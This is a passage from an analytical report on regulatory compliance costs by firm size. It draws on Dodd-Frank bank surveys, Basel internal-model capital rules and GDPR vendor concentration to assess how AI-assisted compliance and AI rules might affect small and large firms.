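Fixed costs look modest among larger firms, where exemptions matter less. Compliance costs fall from 1.67% of the wage bill at firms with 500 workers to 1.4% at firms with 4,000 or more. If both groups faced the same rules, this would mean that only roughly a sixth of the compliance cost at a 500-worker firm was fixed, with the rest growing in step with the wage bill. The true fraction could be higher, because the largest firms face some rules that others don't.

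European figures also suggest a much smaller difference than 100 to 1. According to the European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025), bureaucracy costs EU firms about 1.1% of turnover, and small and medium-sized firms 1.8%. The first figure includes small and medium-sized firms, so the gap between them and large firms must be somewhat wider. The bank describes the figure as the cost of time spent on regulatory requirements, so it may leave out equipment and outside fees. Even so, 1.8% for all regulation makes 8% for a single rule look like an extreme case. The 8% example is still useful because opponents of strict rules often have such a case in mind, but analysing a real proposal requires its own value of F.

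### Adding variable costs and exemptions

Some costs of an AI rule will grow with the firm. A company with more customers has more incidents to report, more complaints to answer and more decisions for human reviewers to check. These variable costs can be very large. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2015 article in which HSBC spends $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. A formula with only a fixed cost F would not produce a figure like that for a giant bank.

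To include these costs, let b be the share of variable cost that AI removes:

burden after automation = ((1 − a)F + p) / R + (1 − b)v

If half of the small firm's $400,000 bill is fixed and the other half is a variable cost equal to 4% of revenue, its burden is still 8%. The large firm pays the same $200,000 fixed cost plus $20 million in variable cost, so its burden is 4.04%. The small firm's burden is then about twice the large firm's, compared with 100 times when the whole bill is fixed. If AI removes three quarters of both kinds of cost and the tool costs each firm $20,000, the small firm's burden falls to 2.4% and the large firm's to about 1%.

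The small firm's position is the same as in Case 1, where all costs were fixed and the cheap tool saved each firm $280,000. The large firm now saves about $15 million. A large firm with high variable costs has much more reason to oppose the rule because of its own costs, and to invest in automating compliance.

Where rules exempt small firms, the comparison also needs a third firm just above the size threshold. Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024), in *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses*, describe a hump that companies must climb as they grow, and note that companies sometimes bunch just below the size at which a burdensome rule applies.

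Suppose the $400,000 rule exempts firms with revenue below $10 million, and that firms make a profit of 10% of revenue before compliance costs. A firm with revenue of $9.9 million makes $990,000. If it grows to $10 million, it makes $1 million but pays $400,000 to comply, and its profit does not return to $990,000 until its revenue reaches $13.9 million. The cheap tool from Case 1 lowers that threshold to $11.1 million. The costly tool from Case 2 lowers it only to $13.7 million, so with that tool the exemption would still discourage growth almost as much as it does without AI.

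## Check the estimate against bank compliance after Dodd-Frank

The worked example used invented figures, so this section compares it with a real case. American banks of very different sizes have operated under the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of strict rules, for more than a decade, and researchers have asked them what compliance costs.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Act set tougher standards for the largest banks, restricted banks' trading on their own account, made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Government Accountability Office found 236 provisions that required regulators to write new rules (*Community Banks and Credit Unions*, 2018). A rough measure of the result is the number of words such as "must" and "shall not" in federal banking regulations, which rose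 from 28,875 in 2009 to 53,974 in 2016, according to the Baker Institute's *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act*.

Small banks objected that they had not caused the crisis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, surveyed about 200 banks with assets of up to $10 billion and reported rising compliance costs and "tremendous frustration". The Congressional Research Service examined 14 major rules that regulators issued after 2010 and found that 13 of them exempted small banks or gave them easier terms, so critics who said regulators treated every bank alike were mostly wrong.

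### What banks report spending

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) offers the best evidence on compliance burden by bank size. Thomas Siems is chief economist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state banking regulators. Every year CSBS asks community banks, which are mostly small, local lenders, to estimate what share of their spending in each of five categories goes to compliance. Siems matched the answers from the 2015 to 2024 surveys, which covered between 370 and 606 banks a year, to the banks' financial reports. He then compared the smallest quarter of banks by assets with the largest quarter.

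The table gives the share of each type of expense that banks attributed to compliance. The last two columns average the yearly gaps between the two groups.

| Type of expense | Smallest banks, range over ten years | Largest banks, range over ten years | Average gap, 2015–2019 (points) | Average gap, 2020–2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 8.5 | 6.6 |
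| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 29.9 | 27.8 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The smallest banks reported a higher share in every category in every year. The gap was statistically significant in all ten years for personnel, data processing and consulting, but only in 2017 for legal costs.

The consulting figures look dramatic but may matter least. If a small bank hires a consultant only once a year, for a compliance review, compliance accounts for all of its consulting spending, however little it spends. Personnel matters more because it is the largest expense. Bongers, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, puts salaries and benefits at 54% of community banks' overhead in 2025, and median overhead at 2.68% of assets for banks with less than $250 million in assets and 2.56% for all community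 banks.

Combining those figures with the 2024 survey gives a rough estimate in dollars. A bank with $150 million in assets would spend about $300,000 a year on compliance staff, or 0.20% of assets. A bank with $1.5 billion would spend about $2 million, or 0.13%. The larger bank has ten times the assets but spends between six and seven times as much. A typical community bank earns a profit of about 1% of assets, so the difference of 0.07% of assets equals roughly a fifteenth of the small bank's profit.

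The estimate seems to be the right order of magnitude. Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest* reports a Federal Reserve study in which total compliance costs averaged 7.2% of community banks' overhead. The staff costs above come to 7.5% of overhead at the small bank and 5.2% at the large one, excluding software, auditors and consultants.

### How much of the cost is fixed

These figures can also test the assumption behind the worked example, that the whole compliance bill is fixed. Suppose a fraction f of a small bank's compliance cost is fixed, the rest grows in proportion to size, and the large bank is m times as big. The small bank's compliance share will then be r times the large bank's, where:

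r = 1 / (1 − f + f/m)

Rearranging gives:

f = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/m)

In 2024 each bank in the bottom group had less than $188 million in assets and each bank in the top group had more than $922 million, so every bank in the top group was at least 4.9 times as big as any bank in the bottom group. The table shows f for two values of m.

| Type of expense, 2024 | Smallest ÷ largest (r) | Fixed part if the large bank is 5 times as big | Fixed part if it is 10 times as big |
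|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 13.9% ÷ 9.6% = 1.45 | 39% | 34% |
| Data processing | 18.0% ÷ 11.1% = 1.62 | 48% | 43% |
| Consulting | 49.3% ÷ 19.5% = 2.53 | 76% | 67% |

Siems and Ross conclude in *Too Small to Scale*, a summary of the research, that regulatory costs behave more like a fixed overhead than a variable cost. By this calculation, that is true of consulting, but less than half of the cost of staff and data processing is fixed. The calculation assumes that both groups face the same rules and that their total spending on each item grows in line with their assets. Exemptions break the first assumption, so the calculation misses some of the fixed cost that the smallest banks would otherwise pay.

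For an AI rule that exempts or goes easier on small firms, a reasonable starting assumption is that about half of the compliance cost is fixed. The example that split the small firm's $400,000 cost evenly between fixed and variable is closer to the banking record than the one that treated all of it as fixed. If the rule makes no such concessions, the fixed share should be higher.

### How far to trust the surveys

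Siems's results are consistent over ten years, but the figures are bankers' own estimates. CRS's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* points out that banks do not keep separate accounts of the compliance work spread through their operations. Bankers therefore have to guess, and those who resent regulation may guess high. Participation was voluntary, and about a tenth of American banks answered each year. Even the "largest" banks in the study are community banks, so it doesn't show how a small bank compares with JPMorgan Chase.

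The surveys also can't isolate the effect of Dodd-Frank, because they cover all bank regulation and the first one Siems used dates from 2015, five years after the Act. In the 2025 survey, bankers attributed 27% of their compliance expenses to safety and soundness, 23% to consumer protection and 25% to money-laundering rules, which are decades older than Dodd-Frank (CSBS, 2025).

In GAO's interviews and focus groups, people from more than 60 banks and credit unions complained most about the burden of reporting mortgage data, checking transactions for signs of crime, and telling home buyers the terms and costs of their loans. These rules were complicated, set deadlines, and required staff to check individual reports for accuracy. Regulators replied that the rules were essential to prevent lending discrimination and keep criminals out of the banking system. GAO also found that some banks had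 misunderstood the mortgage disclosure rules and may have been doing things the rules did not require. Some of the burden may therefore have come from misreading the law. An AI adviser might remove that part of the burden, or add to it if its advice was bad.

### Did the rules drive small banks out?

*Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks* (Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, 2013) simulated how hiring extra compliance staff would affect about 5,400 banks with less than $1 billion in assets. It assumed a new employee would cost $70,000 a year at a rural bank and $90,000 at an urban one, and subtracted that cost from each bank's 2012 profits.

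One extra employee would cut the median return on assets by about 0.23 percentage points at banks with less than $50 million in assets, and make 13% of them unprofitable. In the same scenario, banks in the larger size groups would hire more people, but fewer relative to their size. The median return in each of those groups would fall by 0.11 points or less, and at most about 2% of the banks would become unprofitable. With two extra employees, a third of the smallest banks would become unprofitable.

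Feldman and his colleagues chose the hiring figures for illustration, so the simulation shows how fragile the smallest banks are but doesn't measure what Dodd-Frank cost them. It also leaves out any benefit from regulation, such as greater confidence in banks, and slightly overstates the loss by ignoring the tax saving on the extra wages.

In the same simulation, each $7,000 of pay lowers the smallest banks' median return by about 0.0225 points. A compliance tool that did all the work of a $70,000 employee for $7,000 a year would reduce the loss from about 0.23 points to about 0.02. A tool that did half the work for the same price would reduce it to about 0.14.

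Cyree (2016), in *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation*, compared small banks' actual results before and after three laws, using data from 1991 to 2014. He found little sign of extra burden after a 1991 law on deposit insurance and a modest increase in costs after the 2001 PATRIOT Act, which tightened money-laundering checks. After Dodd-Frank, small banks' pretax returns and loans per employee fell while their headcount and pay rose. A heavier compliance load would produce that pattern, but Dodd-Frank followed a deep recession, and a before-and-after comparison has trouble separating the effects of the two.

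The number of community banks fell by about 24% from 2010 to 2017. GAO's *Community Banks* (2018) modelled how many mergers and new banks the state of the economy, local markets and the banks' own characteristics would predict, and found that these factors explained most of the fall. Regulation may have played a small part. GAO also judged that regulation's effect on profits was probably modest, although many banks had hired or moved staff to deal with the rules. It cautioned that its results need careful reading because the combined effect of many rules is hard to measure.

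Feldman reached a similar view of consolidation despite his own simulation. In American Banker's *The Surprising Truth About Community Bank Consolidation*, he reported that the number of community banks was falling by about 3.5% a year at the end of 2013, compared with roughly 3% a year over the previous 20 years. Siems counts 5,338 American commercial banks in 2015 and 3,914 in 2024, a fall of 3.4% a year. Siems and Ross say that the decline accelerated after 2010 and call regulation a significant contributor, but on these numbers any acceleration was slight.

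Some evidence points the other way. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that small loans' share of banks' business lending fell by 9 percentage points at larger banks after 2010 and by twice as much at small ones. GAO, by contrast, found that community banks' small-business lending grew by 5% from 2013 to 2017, after adjusting for mergers. Both can be true, since small loans can grow more slowly than large ones. GAO's survey also found that most community banks had changed how they lend to small businesses, usually by asking for more documents and taking longer, and most blamed regulation.

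In the 2025 CSBS survey, 12% of banks said they had received and seriously considered a takeover offer, twice as many as the year before. The main reason they gave was that they could not achieve economies of scale. Compliance is one of several costs that a larger bank can spread more widely. The bank record therefore supports the claim that rules weigh more on small firms, but it gives much less support to the claim that rules drive them out.

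### A decade of compliance software

RegTech vendors sold banks a growing range of compliance tools over the period of Siems's surveys, but the gap between small and large banks in the share of costs spent on compliance did not close. It narrowed somewhat in personnel and data processing and widened in accounting and auditing. The smallest banks spent an average of 14.0% of their personnel costs on compliance in the first five years of the surveys and 12.3% in the last five, but the figure was back to 13.9% by 2024.

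The data-processing figures are especially relevant to automation because they should include spending on compliance software. In 2024 the smallest banks spent 18.0% of their data-processing budgets on compliance, and the largest spent 11.1%. Small banks are at a disadvantage here too because software has fixed costs. Siems writes that small banks often can't afford the upfront price of RegTech, so they do the work by hand. Many also depend on outside vendors for their main computer systems.

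But a high data-processing share can also come from a bank replacing a compliance clerk with a program, which raises its software spending, lowers its staff spending, and may save money overall. The surveys don't record which banks bought compliance tools, so they can't show whether those banks did better than the rest. They also don't show how large the gap would have been without the software.

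The surveys show even less about generative AI, since the last one Siems used dates from spring 2024. Older compliance software mostly moves data, fills in forms and flags unusual transactions, while people still have to read the rules, investigate the flags and write up the results. Generative AI can do much of this work, which bankers complained about to GAO. It could also cost less upfront if a bank can use a general AI service instead of buying a specialized system. The ten-year record is therefore good evidence that buying software does not by itself remove a small firm's disadvantage, but weak evidence about how much AI will save.

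Newer figures on banks show more interest in AI than savings from it. About 53% of the banks in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) said they were testing AI or using it in limited ways. Half of community banks plan to use new technology such as AI to cut costs, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026). Yet in a survey of 409 banks reported in Georgia CEO's *Bank Executives Cite Economy, Cybersecurity Risks as Top Concerns* (2026), 87% of executives said their staff had stayed the same size or grown over three years. Bongers found that community banks' overhead reached a five-year high in 2025. A bank can grow while its compliance work gets cheaper, so AI may have saved banks money, but not yet enough to show in the totals.

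AI also creates compliance work. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank with a ten-person compliance department can prepare for those questions more easily than one whose compliance officer also runs the loan desk.

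CSBS has asked bankers the same question about compliance costs every year since 2015, so later surveys can show whether AI changes the pattern. If it does, the gap should shrink first in personnel and consulting, where people do most of the work.

### The 2018 relief law

In February 2018, the U.S. House Committee on Small Business held a hearing on GAO's report about compliance burdens. Its chairman, Steve Chabot, had asked for the report, and he called excessive red tape "a real threat to entrepreneurs, start-ups, and small businesses". Three months later, President Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, usually known by its Senate number, S. 2155. It had passed the Senate 67 to 31, with support from both parties.

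Small banks got a good deal from it:

- Banks with less than $10 billion in assets and little trading no longer had to follow Dodd-Frank's restrictions on trading.
- Banks of that size could choose a single, simpler test of whether they had enough capital.
- Lenders that made few mortgages could report less data about them.
- Healthy banks with up to $3 billion in assets could have a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12. The previous limit was $1 billion.

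S. 2155 also eased the rules for much larger banks. Dodd-Frank had imposed its tougher standards, including regular stress tests, on banks with $50 billion or more in assets. The new law raised that threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion.

The burden on small banks does not justify that change. One extra compliance employee at $70,000 lowers return on assets by almost a quarter of a percentage point at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets, but by less than a ten-thousandth of a point at a bank with $200 billion. Supporters of the higher threshold also argued that regional banks are simpler than Wall Street banks and that their failure would do less damage. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, tested that argument in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve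 blamed the bank's managers, its supervisors, and the looser standards the Fed had adopted in response to the 2018 law.

GAO found that regulation had only a modest effect on community banks, but it published the finding in August 2018, three months after the relief law passed and too late to influence the vote. BloombergQuint's *Government Study Refutes Trump's Claim That Crisis Rules Hurt Banks* contrasted the finding with the rhetoric that had supported the law.

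Since Dodd-Frank, relief for small and large banks has often come at the same time. Regulators eased a capital rule for the largest banks in November 2025 and, around the same time, proposed lowering the simpler capital requirement for community banks from 9% to 8%, according to American Banker's *Survey*. By contrast, a measure in a 2026 housing law is aimed at community banks and could give up to 188 more of them the 18-month examination cycle (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). When someone proposes softening an AI rule to help start-ups, it is worth checking the size of the largest company that would benefit.

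Bankers' concern about regulation has since fallen. In the 2024 survey, nearly 89% of community bankers called regulation a very or extremely important risk, tying it for first among external risks. In 2025, 75% did, and regulation ranked sixth. ABA Banking Journal (2025) linked the drop to the political shift after President Trump took office. One banker told CSBS that regulators had paused what he considered an onerous Dodd-Frank rule on collecting data about small-business loans.

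Cheaper compliance is an unlikely explanation. CSBS also runs a quarterly index of bankers' expectations, in which a score above 100 is positive. The score for regulatory burden jumped from 100 at the end of 2024 to a record 130 in the first quarter of 2025, far too quickly for compliance budgets to have changed much. Bankers now ranked the cost of technology above regulation as a risk, and about 78% called it very or extremely important. That cost includes many of the tools that would automate compliance.

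The change in mood may not last. CSBS (2026) reported in July that the regulatory score had fallen again and that conditions might not be easing as much as bankers had indicated a quarter earlier.

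## Check whether the rule rewards firms that can build their own models, as Basel did

The bank surveys measure what it costs banks of different sizes to meet much the same rules. The international Basel standards on bank capital gave large banks another kind of advantage. A bank that could afford to build its own risk models usually faced a lower capital requirement than one that could not. The burden formula omits this advantage because it assumes that every firm faces the same requirements.

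### How Basel let banks choose

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, including their customers' deposits. When loans go bad, the first losses fall on the bank's capital, which is its owners' money. A bank with too little capital can fail and leave depositors or taxpayers with the bill, so regulators set a minimum for each loan:

minimum capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories with fixed weights. Most company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank that lent £100 to a company needed at least £8 of capital, however risky the company was. Since riskier companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to prefer lending to them.

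Basel II, the 2004 agreement, tried to fix this by giving banks a choice. Under the standardized approach, a bank takes its risk weights from the regulators' table. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank uses its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and a formula in the rules turns that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

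Qualifying to use models was slow and expensive. In Germany, a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it, and then validate it every year, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). Many banks ended up with more than 100 models. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, only 45 applied, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Regulators had set the formula so that models would give slightly lower capital requirements on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building them.

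### The size at which a model pays

An example shows why only large banks applied. It uses British mortgages of less than half the value of the home. Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II*, report that in 2015 the standard weight on these loans was 35%, while the average weight from banks' models was about 30 points lower, or roughly 5%. On £1 billion of such loans:

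- standard weight: £1 billion × 35% × 8% = £28 million of capital
- model weight: £1 billion × 5% × 8% = £4 million of capital

The model frees £24 million of capital. The bank doesn't save £24 million, because it still has to fund the loans, but it can replace its owners' money with borrowed money, which is cheaper. Suppose owners expect a return 6 percentage points above the interest on borrowing. The bank then saves £1.44 million a year. Suppose also that the model costs £3 million a year, including approval and upkeep. (The 6 points and the £3 million are invented.) The loan book at which the model pays for itself is:

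break-even loan book = M / (d × k × s)

Here M is the model's yearly cost, d is the difference between the two risk weights, k is the 8% requirement and s is the extra cost of owners' money. A bank breaks even with £3 million / (0.30 × 0.08 × 0.06), or about £2.1 billion, of these loans. A bank with £500 million would spend £3 million to save £720,000, so it stays with the table. A bank with £50 billion would save £72 million. It would probably need more than one model, but the savings would cover 24.

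In the earlier examples, a large firm spread a fixed cost over more revenue. Under Basel, a large bank also gets a larger benefit, because building its own model lowers the capital requirement on every loan it holds.

### What happened to small banks

*Bank size and risk-taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) sets out a theory of competing banks that are tempted to take risks at other people's expense. Requiring every bank to use internal models gives a better result than a flat requirement, provided the models don't cost too much. If banks can choose, large banks gain a competitive advantage, and the fiercer competition pushes small banks into riskier lending, partly because a bank with thinner profits has less to lose from a gamble. An early version, which Schnabel (2005) presented under the same title, added that small banks could gain if models applied to everyone, and that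 giving banks a choice could even raise risk in the economy as a whole. In this theory, the harm to small banks comes from making internal models optional, not from the models themselves.

Benetton and colleagues tested part of this on the British mortgage market. Before Basel II, every home loan had a weight of 50%. Afterwards the weights fell for all lenders, but much further for those with models, and furthest on loans that were small relative to the value of the home. The study used data on about 7 million mortgages from 2005 to 2015 to compare lenders with and without models, before and after the change, on loans above and below 75% of the home's value. Lenders with models lowered the price of the safer loans, those below 75%, relative to the riskier ones by 0.31 percentage points more than other lenders did. The share of safer loans in their lending also rose by 11 percentage points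 more.

In a second test, they compared lenders' risk weights from 2009 to 2015 and found that lowering the weight by 1 point cut the interest rate by about 0.01 points. The 30-point gap therefore cut the rate by about 0.30 points, which saves someone who borrows £100,000 over 15 years around £170 a year. That is enough to matter, because only 0.20 points separated the cheapest two-year deal from the tenth cheapest on one comparison website in November 2016. The saving is also about twice the one in the worked example, so the break-even size there may be too high.

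Small lenders, which tended to have less sophisticated risk management, therefore ended up with more of the riskier mortgages. This fits the theory, though Benetton and colleagues explain it slightly differently. Small lenders' disadvantage was only about half as large on loans above 80% of the home's value, so those were the loans where they could still compete. Benetton and colleagues did not test whether the models' low weights were accurate.

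*Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* (Garbarino, Kirwin and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, found that cutting the capital requirement by 1 percentage point lowers mortgage rates by 0.10 to 0.16 points. *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure* (Benetton, 2018) estimated a model of the whole market and found that the unequal rules increased concentration because large lenders exploited their regulatory advantage.

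The British case resembles Case 2 in the invented example, where the small firm paid for an expensive tool. Small lenders' own requirements fell from 50% to 35% on most loans, but they still became less competitive.

### Were the models right?

A lower capital requirement is fair if the loans are safer. Behn and colleagues tested whether they were, using the German central bank's register of large loans. Banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For a few years, a company could therefore have one loan whose estimated default risk affected the lender's capital requirement and another, from a different bank, whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year.

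Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by roughly an eighth or more. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, so the loans were no safer. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk.

Banks underestimated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest. The formula is steepest for these borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same company. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase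 of 76%.

Behn and colleagues do not call this fraud. The gap appeared in new loans, perhaps because loan officers had less reason to record bad news that was hard to verify. Estimates for existing loans did not drop when a bank moved them to the new approach. Among the 45 banks that used models, the bigger ones underestimated risk less, so the large banks' advantage came mainly from having models at all. That advantage was still valuable, because banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

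The study period includes the financial crisis, when defaults were unexpectedly high, but comparing within the same company and year largely removes that problem. It is harder to say whether the reform did more harm than good, because companies may have benefited from the extra lending and the study does not weigh that benefit against the harm.

Supervisors had inspected and approved these models, but that did not stop the bias. The approval process was also too expensive for most small banks, so they could not use their own models.

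### How regulators responded

The last part of the next agreement, Basel III, dates from 2017 and includes an output floor, which stops a bank's models from bringing its total risk-weighted loans and other assets below 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give. The floor applies to the bank's total, but applying it to the mortgages in the worked example shows the effect. The lowest possible weight becomes 72.5% of 35%, or about 25%, so a model can lower the weight by less than 10 points instead of 30. The bank with £50 billion of loans would save about £23 million a year instead of £72 million.

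The floor also raises the amount of lending a bank needs before building its own model is worth the cost, from £2.1 billion to £6.5 billion. It narrows the gap between the largest and smallest banks, but makes models a worse investment for mid-sized banks.

The United States already had a stricter floor. Dodd-Frank's Collins Amendment makes the generally applicable capital requirement a minimum for all banks, so the largest banks have to calculate their capital ratios by both methods and meet the stricter result. A big American bank therefore paid for models that often didn't reduce its capital requirement.

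In March 2026 American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Federal Reserve staff argue that the model-based approach added complexity and burden without enough benefit (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). The largest banks would instead use a single, more detailed table. Banks could still use models for their trading, and the proposal omits the international floor for trading, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

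One part of the proposal still rewards a bank for its own assessments. According to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a loan to a company would get a weight of 65% if the bank's internal ratings classed the company as investment grade, meaning unlikely to default. The bank would have to use these ratings in its business decisions, update them at least once a year and have them independently validated, and it could not rely solely on an outside firm's ratings. Under the revised table for other banks, the same loan would have a weight of 95%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). A $10 million loan would therefore require $520,000 of capital at the lower weight and $760,000 at the higher one.

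Smaller banks could choose the large banks' approach and its 65% weight. Regulators estimate that it would cut requirements by 5 to 10% for about a third of banks with less than $100 billion in assets. But Debevoise doubts that many will choose it, since it is more work to run and their ordinary requirements would fall anyway. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026) that the proposal requires nothing of community banks that don't opt in.

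The 2026 proposals and planned changes to stress tests would together lower the main capital requirement by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for banks with less than $100 billion. Unlike the 2018 relief law, they would give the smallest banks the largest percentage cut.

The 2018 law offered community banks a simpler capital test, the community bank leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Regulators completed changes to it in April 2026. The test saves small banks a lot of calculation, but a simpler rule for small firms can also be stricter, since a bank with very safe loans may have to hold more capital than the risk weights would require.

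The proposals for large banks were not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who objected to the proposals, argued that keeping the standardized calculation as a floor would ensure that the rules comply with the Collins Amendment, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

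### Would an AI rule work the same way?

An AI rule recreates the Basel problem when the result of a firm's own test decides how much the rule requires of that firm. Many AI rules let developers test their own systems, but that alone doesn't cause the problem. Under the EU's AI Act, the ten-person firm with the hiring software assesses its own compliance, but it has to meet the same requirements as the largest companies.

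Article 6 of the Act has such a clause. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the high-risk duties by documenting an assessment that the system poses no significant risk. The clause doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it wouldn't help the hiring firm. A safety rule for the most advanced models could go further, for example by excusing a developer from extra safeguards if its own evaluations find no dangerous capabilities.

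Suppose a rule costs a developer $400,000 a year for each product, and a developer with an accepted evaluation programme can skip $240,000 of that. If the programme costs $1 million a year whatever the number of products, it pays only for a developer with five or more. If AI cuts the cost of the programme to $200,000, it pays for a developer with one. (These figures are invented too.)

Cheap modelling would do the same for a bank. The table shows the break-even loan book from the mortgage example at three model costs.

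| Model cost per year | Break-even loan book, no floor | Break-even loan book, with the 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| £3 million | £2.1 billion | £6.5 billion |
| £1.2 million | £830 million | £2.6 billion |
| £300,000 | £210 million | £650 million |

If the cost of qualifying to use their own models fell far enough, nearly every firm would qualify, and the outcome would be close to the one Hakenes and Schnabel found favourable, in which everyone uses models. This is the best argument that AI could remove the advantage Basel gave to firms with their own models instead of adding to it.

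But to qualify, a firm needs data as well as a tested model. The typical company loan in the German study had an estimated default risk of 0.38% a year, so a bank with 1,000 such loans would see about four defaults a year, too few to calibrate a model well. A small AI developer with a handful of customers would likewise see too few incidents. Automation also wouldn't remove a waiting period like Germany's three years of prior use. German supervisors delayed some approvals because they could not examine all the models at once, even though only 45 banks applied. If hundreds of firms applied, a small one might wait years unless the regulator automated its own work too.

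Cheaper modelling could also make the bias worse. A firm that can build fifty evaluations for the price of one can submit the one with the most favourable result. Researchers caught the German banks because several banks had rated the same company and later defaults showed which ratings were accurate. An AI developer is usually the only one that evaluates its unreleased model, and the harms that matter most may be too rare to show whether its evaluation was accurate.

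For these reasons, an AI rule that rewards a developer's own evaluations needs a floor of duties that no evaluation result can remove. It should also specify how it treats firms that rent their evaluations. A condition like the American one, which stops banks from relying solely on outside ratings, would exclude many small developers however cheap the tools became, unless lawmakers added a safe harbour for approved tools.

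## Check whether business will move to large firms, as it did under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unlike the Basel rules, has no discount for large firms. Google and Facebook still gained market share in its first weeks, because other businesses cut back on outside suppliers and were more likely to drop the small ones. The burden formula leaves out the customers a firm loses this way.

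The EU passed the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It covers firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU, even if the firms are elsewhere. Personal data include internet addresses and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. A firm needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to use the data. It must also protect the data, record how it uses them, report breaches, and answer requests to see, correct or delete them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. The economist Diego Jiménez Hernández says the law affects more than 20 million firms and has no minimum firm size.

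The GDPR can hurt a small company that places adverts on other firms' websites in three ways. The company has to pay for records, notices and legal advice. It also earns less because it can no longer track people who refuse consent, and it may withdraw a service that is no longer worth running. A website that used to hire it may decide to keep only Google, even if the small company's paperwork is perfect. AI can do much of the paperwork but is less help with lost data and lost customers, so it matters how much of the damage came from each of the three.

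### Lost customers

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how websites changed the vendors that supply them with adverts, visitor statistics, videos or social media buttons. They took the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and loaded more than 27,000 of them in a browser that appeared to be in France. The browser contacts a site's vendors when it loads a page, so the researchers could list each site's vendors. They did this 14 times between late May and early December 2018, starting just before the GDPR deadline.

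A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the fall came within days. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage shares, in this case their shares of all links between websites and vendors. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171.

That index counts each Google service as a separate vendor. Google's total share of the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. If the index treated Google as one company, Google alone would contribute about 830 points before the deadline and 1,020 after it. That is an increase of about 190 points, and American regulators scrutinise mergers that add 100 points. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%.

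Google and Facebook lost customers too. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78.3% to 72.0% of sites, and Facebook from 49.8% to 45.0%. They gained market share only because smaller vendors lost proportionally more.

The table shows the change in the index for the four largest types of vendor. The last column covers sites that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor and then dropped one.

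| Type of vendor | Concentration after one week | Concentration after 27 weeks | Sites that kept the leader, after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% | – |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | 98.9% kept Google |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | 74.3% kept Google |
| Visitor measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% | 93.5% kept Google |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | 87.2% kept Facebook |

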